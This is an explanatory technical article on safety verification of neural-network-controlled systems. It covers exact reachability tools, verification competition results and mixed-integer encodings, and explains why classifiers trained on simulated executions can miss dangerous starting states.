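# Black-box verification of neural-network-controlled systems: why classifiers trained on executions give only approximate safety verdicts

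## What is being verified, and what counts as a verdict?

A neural-network-controlled system is a physical system, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot, in which a trained neural network chooses the control inputs. The network is a mathematical function, and training sets its many adjustable numbers, called weights. Safety verification asks whether the system can reach a dangerous condition, such as a collision, from a given range of starting conditions. An analyst who has both the weights and the system's equations of motion can sometimes prove the answer with software. An analyst who can only run or simulate the system often does so from many starting conditions, records which runs end badly, and trains a second program, called a classifier, to predict the outcome from other starting conditions. The classifier's answers are approximate, so it can miss real dangers or raise false alarms.

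### The closed loop and its one true label

The physical system is the *plant*, and the network that steers it is the *controller*. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes a plant that moves continuously according to a differential equation. At regular intervals, the controller samples the plant's state (positions, speeds, angles), runs the network on it and issues a command, which stays constant until the next one. The plant and controller together form the *closed loop*. An *execution* is one run of the closed loop from one starting state, up to a fixed time bound. The *unsafe set* is the set of states that the system must never enter.

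Their worked example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and a standard benchmark in this field. The original design stores its advice in tables of over 2 gigabytes, too large for older avionics. An alternative replaces them with 45 small networks that together need about 3 megabytes. The plant is the pair of aircraft, the command is one of five turn rates, and the unsafe set contains every state in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart. Clavière and colleagues start each encounter with the aircraft 8,000 feet apart and follow it for 20 seconds.

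"Safe" therefore always means safe up to some time. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) defines what it means for a controller to be "certified safe to horizon *H*", where *H* is the number of control steps.

A system is *deterministic* if the starting state fixes the whole execution. Clavière and colleagues show that their closed loop has this property. A network always gives the same output for the same input, and as long as the plant's rate of change does not vary too steeply with its state, the differential equation has exactly one solution for each sequence of commands. Each starting state then has one outcome, and that gives it one true label. Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018), in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, write this as a function. For a starting state *s*, an unsafe set *U* and a time bound *T*:

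*F\**(*s*) = 1 if the execution from *s* enters *U* at some time between 0 and *T*, and *F\**(*s*) = 0 otherwise.

States with label 1 are *positive* and all others are *negative*. As in a medical test, a positive result is bad. *F\** is the true classifier, which exists even if nobody can compute it, and other classifiers are trained to approximate it.

The starting state has to include everything that affects the outcome. If two cars start at the same distance and speed but one is on ice, distance and speed alone do not determine the label. Phan and colleagues therefore treat each fixed parameter as an extra state variable that never changes. Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems*, likewise put unknowns such as an aircraft's mass into the vector that they classify. Real randomness is harder to include in the state. In *Learning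 Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), the outcome of a run is random, so the same state can lead to a safe stop once and a fall the next time, and a classifier can learn only a probability. It is easier to judge how reliable a learned verdict is in the deterministic case, because run-to-run noise cannot explain a wrong label.

### A braking car

In an invented example, a car starts 60 metres from an obstacle. Its starting speed *v* is between 10 and 30 m/s, and the road's grip *m* is between 0.3 (slippery) and 0.9 (dry). A network takes distance, speed and grip as inputs and outputs a brake command *u* between 0 and 1. The car decelerates at 9.81·*m*·*u* metres per second squared. The unsafe set contains every state in which the car touches the obstacle. The time bound is 20 seconds, by which time the car has always either stopped or crashed. Since the starting distance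 is fixed, a starting state is a pair (*v*, *m*), and the starting states fill a rectangle 20 wide and 0.6 high, with an area of 12.

No controller could prevent some of the crashes. Even with full braking from the first instant, the car needs *v*²/(2·9.81·*m*) metres to stop, which is more than 60 whenever *v*² exceeds about 1,177·*m*. This happens above 18.8 m/s on the most slippery road, and at no speed within the range on the driest. These fast starts on slippery roads take up about a fifth of the rectangle.

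Everywhere else a crash is avoidable, often easily. At 20 m/s and a grip of 0.7, full braking stops the car in 29 metres, so the controller could wait a second and a half and still stop short of the obstacle. Suppose the network prevents every avoidable crash except in one small pocket, 0.05 m/s wide and 0.02 of grip high, where it brakes too late. The pocket has an area of 0.001 out of a total of 12, or about 8.3 in 100,000 of the starting states. The car still stops in time from starting states just outside the pocket.

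### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the work on verifying neural networks concerns the network alone. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the usual form of a property: a precondition on the inputs, a call to the network, and a postcondition on the outputs. One of its examples, from ACAS Xu, requires the network's score for "do nothing" to be below 1,500 whenever the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft itself is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder is flying at 60 feet per second or less. The system chooses the action with the lowest score. For the car, a comparable property would be that *u* is at least 0.9 whenever the obstacle is within 20 metres and the speed is above 10 m/s.

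A property like that can hold even when the car crashes, because it covers a single evaluation of the network and leaves out what the brakes and the road do next. Bak and Tran (2022) make this point about the aircraft system in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They analysed the closed loop and found collisions, usually in under a minute of computing, even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to each command, and an intruder that flies straight ahead. In one collision, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network commanded a turn that brought it back in.

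The closed-loop question is also easier to state. Engineers train a network because nobody can write down the right brake command for every input, but "do not hit the obstacle" is a complete requirement. Clavière and colleagues give this as their reason for verifying the whole system.

From here on, *verification* means checking whether any state in a given set of starting states is positive. Equivalently, it means checking whether the *reachable set*, which contains every state that executions from the starting set can reach, touches the unsafe set. For the braking car's whole rectangle, the answer is plainly yes, which is not very informative. The answer is more informative for the strip of starts below 18 m/s, where full braking would always stop the car in about 55 metres or less, so a single positive state means that the controller is at fault. If the pocket lies in that strip, the correct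 verdict on the strip is "unsafe", however small the pocket is.

*State classification* is the problem of determining which states are positive, which requires finding *F\** over the whole range. Phan and colleagues introduced the problem under this name, and they describe verification as the special case of checking whether the initial set contains a positive state. They give two practical reasons for wanting the full map. A disturbance may push a system into a state outside its planned starting set, and an onboard monitor may have to determine within milliseconds where the current state leads. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) similarly distinguishes two kinds of computation. Working forward from a worst-case starting set checks the system as a whole, while working backward from the unsafe set identifies the states from which safety is guaranteed.

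"Verification" sometimes covers both problems. For instance, *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) uses the word for identifying the initial states from which a system meets its specification, which is state classification.

### Verdicts, proofs and errors

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for network verifiers in which proof is the standard. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool can prove that the property holds, show that it fails by producing a *counterexample* (an input that breaks it), or give no answer. A correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers generally do not know the right answers beforehand. When tools disagree, the one that reports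 a violation has to supply a counterexample, and the organisers check it by running the network on that input. A single run can confirm a violation this way, but it cannot confirm that a network is safe.

A verification method is *sound* if it never calls an unsafe system safe, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always decides the question. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that always answered "unknown" would be sound. For questions about the network alone, some tools are both sound and complete. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains that complete verifiers end with either a proof or a genuine counterexample, while faster ones may return "unknown" for a property that is true. For the closed loop, Clavière and colleagues note that the safety problem is undecidable when the plant has nonlinear dynamics, which means that no algorithm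 can settle every case, and they aim only for soundness.

Testing yields a weaker verdict. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes a practice in which engineers search for failures and deem a system safe if adequate exploration finds none, or if the estimated probability of failure is low enough. The search for failures is called *falsification*. Any failure it finds is conclusive, but a search that finds none leaves the verification question open.

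Unlike all of these, a trained classifier in its basic form returns 0 or 1 for every state, never "unknown", and gives neither a proof nor a counterexample. A *false negative*, or missed danger, is a positive state that it calls safe. A *false positive*, or false alarm, is a negative state that it calls unsafe. A classifier that labels the car's pocket safe makes a false negative at every state in it, while one that draws the slippery-road crash region too large makes false positives along the region's edge. A single false negative makes a classifier unsound, but false positives do not affect soundness.

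Papers use "false positive" for opposite errors, so it helps to check how each one defines it. Quindlen and colleagues label safe conditions +1, so their "false positive" is an unsafe condition labelled safe, the dangerous error. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses the term in the same way, and *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, defines a verifier's soundness as "no false positives". Readers can't always infer the meaning from the label for "safe". *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) gives safe states the label 1 but uses "false positive" for a safe state called unsafe. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) probably has the clearest terms, "false-safe" and "false-unsafe" rates.

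Error rates also differ in their denominators. Suppose a classifier misjudges only the braking car's starts in the pocket, and starts are drawn uniformly from the rectangle. Phan and colleagues divide missed dangers by all the states tested, which gives about 8 in 100,000. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* divides by only the truly unsafe states, which would give about 42 in 100,000. The false-safe rate divides by the states that the classifier calls safe, which gives about 10 in 100,000. All three figures describe the same mistake, so an error rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

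### What a black box hides

A *black box* is a system that an analyst can run or simulate but whose equations are not available. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a narrow definition, in which the analyst can only pass in inputs and observe outputs. Corso and colleagues also include systems whose model is known but too complex to reason about, such as networks with millions or billions of weights. Sometimes the restriction is deliberate. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) describes how suppliers of ship components can deliver compiled simulation models that run normally but keep their algorithms secret.

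What the analyst can prove depends on which part of the system is hidden. If the analyst of the braking car knows the equation for deceleration but not the network's weights, the stopping-distance calculation still works, and it proves that a fifth of the starting states are positive under any controller. It cannot prove that any of the others are negative, because the analyst cannot rule out a network that never brakes. If the analyst instead knows the weights but not the equation, they can prove facts about the brake command, such as that it reaches 1 whenever the obstacle is close, but they cannot prove that full braking stops the car in time.

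Because both parts are hidden, the verifier can only observe executions, and how much they reveal varies. Some simulators return the whole path of the system. The ship models of Sitorus and colleagues expose only part of the state, and the method of Quindlen and colleagues needs only a safe-or-unsafe label for each run, which a human observer could supply. If the system is deterministic, that label is the exact value of *F\** at the run's starting state, apart from numerical error in the simulator, but it does not determine the value at neighbouring states.

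## What can exact verification prove, and what must it know?

An execution shows the outcome for one starting state. An analyst who has the controller's weights and the plant's equations can reason about a whole set of states at once. Software can do this exactly for many questions about the network alone. For the closed loop, it computes sets guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach.

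### Deciding a property of a network

Exact methods work best on networks of *ReLU* (rectified linear unit) neurons. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If the result is positive, the neuron is *active* and outputs that result. Otherwise, it is *inactive* and outputs 0. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network reduces to a linear map plus a constant, and finding its smallest output over a range of inputs is easy. The difficulty is that *n* neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. A complete verifier has to account for all of them, but it can often dismiss large groups together.

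Suppose a stripped-down controller for the braking car reads only the distance *d* to the obstacle, in metres, and has two neurons:

*h*₁ = max(0, *d* − 8), *h*₂ = max(0, *d* − 12), *u* = 1 − 0.02·*h*₁ + 0.03·*h*₂.

The property to prove is that the brake command *u* is at least 0.9 whenever *d* is between 0 and 20.

The verifier first bounds the output. Over this range *h*₁ lies between 0 and 12 and *h*₂ between 0 and 8, so *u* is at least 1 − 0.02·12 + 0 = 0.76. This bound is too low for the proof because it combines *h*₁ = 12, which occurs at 20 metres, with *h*₂ = 0, which occurs only at 12 metres or less.

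Straight-line bounds are tighter because they preserve the dependence on *d*. On this range, *h*₁ is at most 0.6·*d*, and *h*₂ is at least *s*·(*d* − 12) for every slope *s* between 0 and 1. Substituting both gives *u* ≥ 1 − 0.012·*d* + 0.03·*s*·(*d* − 12). With *s* = 0.4, the terms in *d* cancel, leaving *u* ≥ 0.856, which is still short of 0.9.

The verifier now splits on the first neuron, since *d* − 8 can have either sign:

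- If the neuron is inactive, *d* is at most 8. The second neuron is then inactive too, and *u* is exactly 1.
- If the neuron is active, *d* is between 8 and 20, and *h*₁ equals *d* − 8 with no approximation. The bound becomes *u* ≥ 1 − 0.02·(*d* − 8) + 0.03·*s*·(*d* − 12), and *s* = 2/3 gives *u* ≥ 0.92.

Both cases pass, so the verifier has proved the property for every distance in the range without splitting on the second neuron. If the property had required *u* to be at least 0.95, the active case would have remained undecided. Splitting on the second neuron would then produce two straight pieces that meet at their lowest point, *d* = 12. Running the network there gives *u* = 0.92, which is a counterexample.

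This procedure is called *branch and bound*. It is complete because each split decides one of finitely many neurons, and the bounds are exact once all of them are decided. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the leading verifiers as based on straight-line bounds combined with branch and bound, with the slopes tuned automatically and many cases processed in parallel on graphics processors. The problem remains NP-hard, and no known algorithm is fast on every network.

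### What the verifiers achieve

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 network verification competition, VNN-COMP. Its regular track had 3,373 tasks across 24 benchmarks, and an extended track added six more benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won the regular track by solving 94% of the tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 92%, and PyRAT came third with 79%. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, solved nearly half the tasks (46%) by searching for a counterexample and then computing linear bounds, without ever splitting a task into smaller cases. Much of the winners' lead over it comes from splitting and other refinements.

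A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 tasks on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It solved only 38 of 60 tasks on a set of much smaller networks, though the designers had deliberately included tasks it had already failed to solve. Three tools solved all 186 tasks on the ACAS Xu networks.

The 2025 competition was smaller, with seven ranked tools, 16 benchmarks in the regular track and nine in the extended track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). α,β-CROWN won again. The benchmarks changed between the two years, so the scores do not measure progress directly.

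Sound algorithms can still have unsound implementations. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave answers that the organisers counted as incorrect. These included both false proofs and claimed violations without a valid counterexample, so the count overstates the problem. Agate had 955 incorrect answers and a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect answers, α,β-CROWN had one, and five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none.

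A false proof is also hard to catch, because the scoring detects it only if another tool finds a counterexample. On one benchmark of image-recognition networks, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them, and no tool found a violation, so ACT received full marks. The other 77 answers may be right, but nobody has checked them independently. The organisers' long-term goal is to require tools to output checkable proofs.

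Rounding also complicates verification, because many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, while a computer runs it with limited precision. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must meet its constraints exactly, but the answer still earns full points if the network's output misses its own constraints by no more than 0.0001. Such a counterexample does not count against a tool that proved the property, so two contradictory answers can still both score. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and note that a verdict very close to the boundary can still depend on how the computer runs the network.

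### Why a proof about the network is not a proof about the loop

The two-neuron controller provably brakes at 0.92 or more within 20 metres of the obstacle. But if the car reaches the 20-metre mark at 20 m/s on a road with a grip of 0.7, it crashes, because even full braking needs 29 metres. The proof is still correct because it does not involve the car's speed.

A controller can also fail a requirement without causing a crash. This one fails the stricter requirement of 0.95 at 12 metres, but that is harmless if the car is already crawling by then. To decide whether the car crashes, the analyst has to follow how each command changes the state and how the new state changes the next command.

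### Following a set of states around the loop

Suppose the same controller updates its command once a second and the grip is 0.7. The car starts 18 to 20 metres from the obstacle, moving at 9 to 10 m/s. In the calculation below, all numbers are rounded outwards so that no possible state falls outside the bounds.

1. Enclose the network's outputs. At these distances both neurons are active and *u* = 0.8 + 0.01·*d*, so the command is between 0.98 and 1.
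2. Push the set through the plant's equations. The deceleration is between 6.72 and 6.87 metres per second squared. After one second, the speed is between 2.13 and 3.28 m/s and the distance between 11.36 and 14.44 metres.
3. Check against the unsafe set. The distance only shrinks during that second, so the car was never closer than 11.36 metres.
4. Repeat from the new set. The command is now at least 0.92, so the deceleration is at least 6.31, and the car stops within another 0.86 metres.

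Every car in the starting set therefore stops more than 10 metres short of the obstacle. Two rounds of arithmetic prove this for all of the set's infinitely many states.

The sets in this calculation are *over-approximations*, and they include states that no car reaches. For example, the box after the first second contains the state 11.36 metres and 2.13 m/s, but only the cars that started fastest get that close, and they are still moving at more than 3 m/s. The next step starts from the whole box, including the impossible states, so the excess can grow over many steps until the computed set touches the unsafe set even though no execution does.

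Verification tools limit the excess by using more flexible shapes than boxes, or by splitting the starting set and following each piece separately. For plants whose equations have no simple solution, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, two of the main tools, approximate the motion with a polynomial and add an interval guaranteed to contain the error. This combination is called a *Taylor model*.

To show that the system is unsafe, the tool needs an actual violating run, because a computed set that touches the unsafe set is not enough. CORA, another tool, first simulates random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA recomputes that run with its set-based method, because numerical error in an ordinary simulation could produce a false violation.

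### Results for neural-network-controlled systems

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems, has a category for plants with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest results, which cover four tools and 12 benchmarks. The plants range from a single pendulum, with two state variables, to an airplane and a quadrotor, with 12 each. Some benchmarks contain several tasks, and each tool's developers reported results on the tasks they attempted.

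| Tool | Tasks reported | Proved | Violation found | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach never contradict each other in these results. immrax's result on the Attitude Control task is uncertain because the report's table lists it as violated while the text describes it as verified. In *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, Holzinger and Ladner judged all four tools repeatable.

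An "unknown" verdict often has more to do with the tool than with the system. For one double-pendulum controller, CORA could not reach a verdict, but CROWN-Reach proved the specification in about a minute by splitting the starting set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach proved it in 14 minutes with 72 pieces. On the quadrotor, CORA needed 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour and 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only after each starting range was shrunk to a hundredth of its width, even though simulations suggested that the controller was correct throughout the original ranges.

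No tool that reported a result on the spacecraft-docking benchmark verified it in full. The plant has only four state variables, but the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear specification. CORA's computed set kept growing even though simulated runs looked stable, and JuliaReach proved the specification for only half the range of starting speeds. CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, is hard for a different reason. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so the overestimate in the computed set can build up over 500 steps. CORA verified CartPole only with the starting ranges narrowed to 40% of their original width, and CROWN-Reach returned "unknown".

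These systems are small by VNN-COMP standards. No controller has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and many of the starting sets are narrow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers five tools on the same 12 benchmarks. Four of those tools returned in 2026 with nearly the same verdicts, and most of the progress was in speed.

How a controller is trained can greatly affect how long it takes to verify. One benchmark has two controllers for a robot that must steer around an obstacle. The first had standard training, while the second was trained on whole sets of states to make it more robust. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and just over 2 seconds to verify the second.

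### Splitting inside the loop and working backward

Two methods from 2026 are designed to reduce the excess. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett's algorithm, CLIPPER, extends branch and bound from the network to the whole loop. It treats all the time steps as one long calculation, in which copies of the network alternate with the plant's equations, and can carry linear bounds through many steps. This preserves the link between variables such as the car's speed and distance, which is lost when each step starts from a new box. When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits on a neuron or on the value of a state variable at the start or partway through the run. On two benchmarks with 96 pieces each, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

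Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 tasks from the 2025 ARCH-COMP suite, after replacing continuous motion with discrete time steps. CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that hold and computed reachable sets for the four that do not. CORA, the next best tool, handled eight of the 12 tasks. No tool in the comparison, including CLIPPER, proved the quadrotor or spacecraft docking specifications.

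The other method, presented by Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, computes forward from the starting set for most of the run and backward from the unsafe set for the last few steps. If the forward set never overlaps the unsafe set and does not overlap the backward set when the two calculations meet, no execution can reach the unsafe set. On a simple car model, FABRIC took 47 steps forward and three backward, and was up to seven times faster than forward analysis alone. It was only two or three times faster when the comparison included both of the backward calculations that the full specification needs. FABRIC was slower on an easier benchmark, and its results on Attitude Control were mixed.

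The backward set contains every state that can reach the unsafe set within the given number of steps, so it can also serve as a classifier that labels a state unsafe if it lies in the set and safe otherwise. This classifier has no false negatives, but it can have a huge number of false positives. For Attitude Control, an earlier method produced a five-step backward set with a volume of about 373,000, while the refined method in FABRIC produced one with a volume of about 125. Both sets contain all the dangerous states, so more than 99.9% of the larger set's volume consists of false alarms.

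### Errors in one direction, if the model is right

An over-approximation is a computed set *R̂* that is guaranteed to contain the true reachable set *R*. If *R̂* does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does *R*, so a verdict of "safe" is a proof. If *R̂* does overlap it, the overlap may lie entirely outside *R* and be a false alarm, so the tool has to refine *R̂*, look for a violating run or answer "unknown".

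Falsification is biased toward safe verdicts. SobolBox, a VNN-COMP entry, treats the network as a black box. It samples inputs, searches around the samples with the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. That range lies inside the true one, so the tool can miss violations. Its developer calls its positive verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu, it reported 115 properties as holding, with no known errors. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, the leading tools found 12 violations. SobolBox found ten and lost points on two tasks, which is consistent with missing two violations.

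A classifier trained on executions has no guarantee against either kind of error. Its boundary can lie outside the true danger region in one place, where it labels safe states dangerous, and inside it in another, where it labels dangerous states safe. For example, the car brakes too late from one small pocket of starting states. However finely an over-approximating tool divides the starting set, it can never prove a piece that overlaps the pocket safe, so the danger remains visible as an unproved piece. A classifier can label the whole pocket safe and give no sign of the error.

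The one-sided guarantee applies only to the model that the tool analysed. That model has to include:

- The controller's weights, and when the controller acts. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the single-pendulum specification for a controller that updates at fixed intervals. immrax assumes that the controller updates continuously, and under that assumption it found a violation. Both verdicts can be correct, because they describe different systems.
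- The plant's equations, including anything else that affects its motion. Three tasks that the ARCH-COMP tools proved in continuous time, the single pendulum and two with a cart on a spring, fail in CLIPPER's discrete-time versions. People can be part of the plant too. In a benchmark on aircraft collision avoidance, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved one encounter safe if the pilot always chooses the middle permitted acceleration, and found a near-collision if the pilot always chooses the worst one.
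- Bounds on every error. These cover the approximations in the calculation as well as disturbances to the plant. The simple car model, for instance, allows an unknown error of at most 0.0001 in the acceleration, so the proof does not extend to a car with larger disturbances.

If the plant is a black box, the calculation fails at its second step, because the tool has no equations for propagating the set.

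## Why did earlier exact methods need linear dynamics, and where does that fail?

Exact methods need plant equations that a solver can handle. Some of the first exact methods for neural-network-controlled systems, from 2018 and 2019, translated the whole closed loop into linear constraints, which gave answers without over-approximation for plants with linear equations. Many real plants are nonlinear, and an exact answer about a linear approximation can be wrong about the plant itself.

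### Why a linear plant helps

An *affine* function is a linear map plus a constant. A *piecewise affine* function divides its input space into finitely many regions and applies one affine map in each. A ReLU network is piecewise affine because each pattern of active and inactive neurons determines one affine map. Composing two piecewise affine functions gives another piecewise affine function. If the plant is also affine, then one control step of the closed loop is piecewise affine, and so is any fixed number of steps.

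The braking car has this property as long as its grip is fixed. Suppose the grip is 0.7 and the two-neuron controller updates its command once a second. Between 12 and 20 metres from the obstacle, the brake command is again *u* = 0.8 + 0.01·*d*. If the car is still moving at the end of the second, its distance *d* and speed *v* have changed as follows:

new *d* = *d* − *v* + 3.43·*u*, new *v* = *v* − 6.87·*u*.

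Substituting the command gives the closed loop:

new *d* = 1.034·*d* − *v* + 2.75, new *v* = *v* − 0.069·*d* − 5.49.

Below 12 metres, a different set of neurons is active and the coefficients change, but the map is still affine. The map for two seconds of driving is also affine on each piece, though it can have more pieces.

### One program for several time steps

A *mixed-integer linear program* is a collection of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables have to be whole numbers. A solver can determine whether any assignment satisfies all of them. A ReLU neuron fits this format with the help of one extra variable *z*, which must be 0 or 1. The car's first neuron computes *h* = max(0, *d* − 8). If *d* is between 0 and 20, four inequalities describe it exactly:

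*h* ≥ 0, *h* ≥ *d* − 8, *h* ≤ *d* − 8 + 8·(1 − *z*), *h* ≤ 12·*z*.

If *z* = 1, the second and third inequalities force *h* = *d* − 8, so the neuron is active. If *z* = 0, the first and last force *h* = 0, so it is inactive.

Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, applied this kind of encoding to the closed loop. They require a "linearly definable" plant, meaning that constraints of this type can express its next state exactly. In one of their examples, the controller pushes a 1-kilogram cart along a frictionless track, applying a chosen force for one second at a time. The cart stops at either end of the track, which adds two more pieces, but the plant remains piecewise affine.

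To cover *n* steps, they write *n* copies of the constraints for the network and the plant and link the output of each copy to the input of the next. They then add constraints for the starting set and the unsafe set. The program has a solution if and only if some starting state reaches the unsafe set after exactly *n* steps. A solution gives the whole run, so it is a counterexample. If there is no solution, this proves that no run is in the unsafe set at step *n*, and proving it for every step up to the time bound verifies the system. Overapproximation error does not build up from step to step, because the program never replaces the reachable states with a larger set.

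The drawback is computing time. The problem is NP-complete, and in a pendulum task each extra step added about 1,200 constraints and 246 binary variables. Solving the program took 0.06 seconds for one step and 77 to 150 seconds for eight. Without a limit on the number of steps, the procedure may never finish. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) proved in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* that reachability is undecidable when the same state and action can have several outcomes, so they turned to properties with a time bound.

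### Mapping the safe starting states

A program of this kind gives one answer for a whole starting set. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) instead computes a set of starting states guaranteed to be safe. The paper's robot measures its distance to surrounding obstacles with laser beams (LiDAR), and a ReLU network turns the measurements into control inputs. The plant is linear, so the next state is *A*·*x* + *B*·*u*, where *x* is the current state, *u* the control input, and *A* and *B* fixed matrices.

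The laser measurements complicate this, because a small movement can make a beam miss one obstacle and hit another. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the workspace into regions where each beam always hits the same edge. Within a region, the measurements are an affine function of the robot's position, provided that the scanner keeps a fixed heading. The method then works as follows:

1. Divide the other state variables, such as speed, into small intervals. Together with the regions, these form a finite number of cells.
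2. For each pair of cells, check whether the controller could move the robot from some state in the first to some state in the second in one step.
3. Mark every cell that contains part of an obstacle, then every cell that can lead to a marked cell, and continue until no new cells appear.

The robot never collides if it starts in an unmarked cell. A marked cell may contain safe states, because the method gives every state in a cell the same verdict. The errors are therefore all false alarms, as with the over-approximating tools.

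### How one execution can prove a whole region

Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani (2019), in *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers*, avoid dividing up the state space in advance. Their algorithm starts from individual executions, much as a classifier's training data does, but it expands each execution into a region whose label it can prove. Both the plant and the controller have to be deterministic and piecewise affine. A state counts as safe if its execution reaches a goal region, and as unsafe if its execution leaves a permitted set first. The algorithm repeats five steps:

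1. Pick a random state that has no label yet.
2. Simulate the closed loop from that state. Stop when the execution enters a region already labelled safe (at first, only the goal), enters a region already labelled unsafe, or leaves the permitted set. If none of these happens within a chosen number of steps, leave the state unlabelled.
3. At each step of the execution, record which neurons are active and which piece of the plant applies. Together they determine an affine map and its *affine cell*, the flat-sided region in which that map holds.
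4. Surround the states of the execution with a chain of *polytopes*, which are bounded regions with flat sides. Each polytope has to lie inside the affine cell of its step. The map for that step has to carry it exactly onto the next polytope, and the last polytope has to lie inside the region where the execution ended.
5. Give all these polytopes the label of the execution and add them to a tree, with each one attached to the next in the chain. Later executions can stop as soon as they reach any of them.

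The fourth step is easy to compute because each polytope is a stretched and shifted copy of a simple shape, such as a cube. If the polytope at step *t* has centre *c* and stretching matrix *G*, then the map *A*·*x* + *b* gives the next polytope the centre *A*·*c* + *b* and the matrix *A*·*G*. These conditions and the containment conditions are all linear in the unknowns, so a linear program can find the whole chain. The program maximises a rough substitute for the polytope's volume, because maximising the volume itself is generally much harder.

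The car with a fixed grip of 0.7 shows why this proves something about states that nobody simulated. Suppose the algorithm has already labelled as safe the box from the earlier calculation, 11.36 to 14.44 metres from the obstacle and 2.13 to 3.28 m/s. It now simulates one second from 19 metres and 9.5 m/s. The car ends up at 12.9 metres and 2.7 m/s, inside the safe box. Both neurons were active, so the same affine map applies to every start between 12 and 20 metres. It carries a start into the safe box if

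11.36 ≤ 1.034·*d* − *v* + 2.75 ≤ 14.44 and 2.13 ≤ *v* − 0.069·*d* − 5.49 ≤ 3.28.

These inequalities describe a slanted region that extends from about 16.8 to 20 metres and from about 8.8 to 10.1 m/s. Every state in it is safe, so the algorithm can label any polytope that fits inside it. If the car were a black box, the same run would establish the label of only one state, because we would not have the equations that show which neighbouring states follow the same map.

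Sadraddini and colleagues prove that every label is correct and that, as the number of iterations grows without limit, the algorithm labels essentially every state that reaches the goal or leaves the permitted set. The second result assumes that sampling can hit every part of the state space and that the polytopes do not become arbitrarily small.

If no sample has landed in a small pocket of danger, the pocket stays unlabelled, just as it stays unproved in an over-approximating tool.

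Sadraddini and colleagues tested the algorithm on an inverted pendulum next to a springy wall, with one affine map for free motion and another for contact. With one small network, a thin strip of unsafe states lay inside a large safe region, so a slight change in the starting state could turn success into failure. With another, the algorithm left an area unlabelled. The researchers found that the pendulum kept bouncing off the wall there, so it neither reached the goal nor left the permitted set.

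### The number of cells

Each polytope has to fit inside a single affine cell at every step. A network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ cells, one for each pattern of active neurons, which is 256 for 8 neurons and about 10⁹⁰ for 300. The algorithm computes only the cells that its executions visit, but when the cells are tiny, the polytopes are tiny too, and covering a useful part of the state space takes a huge number of them.

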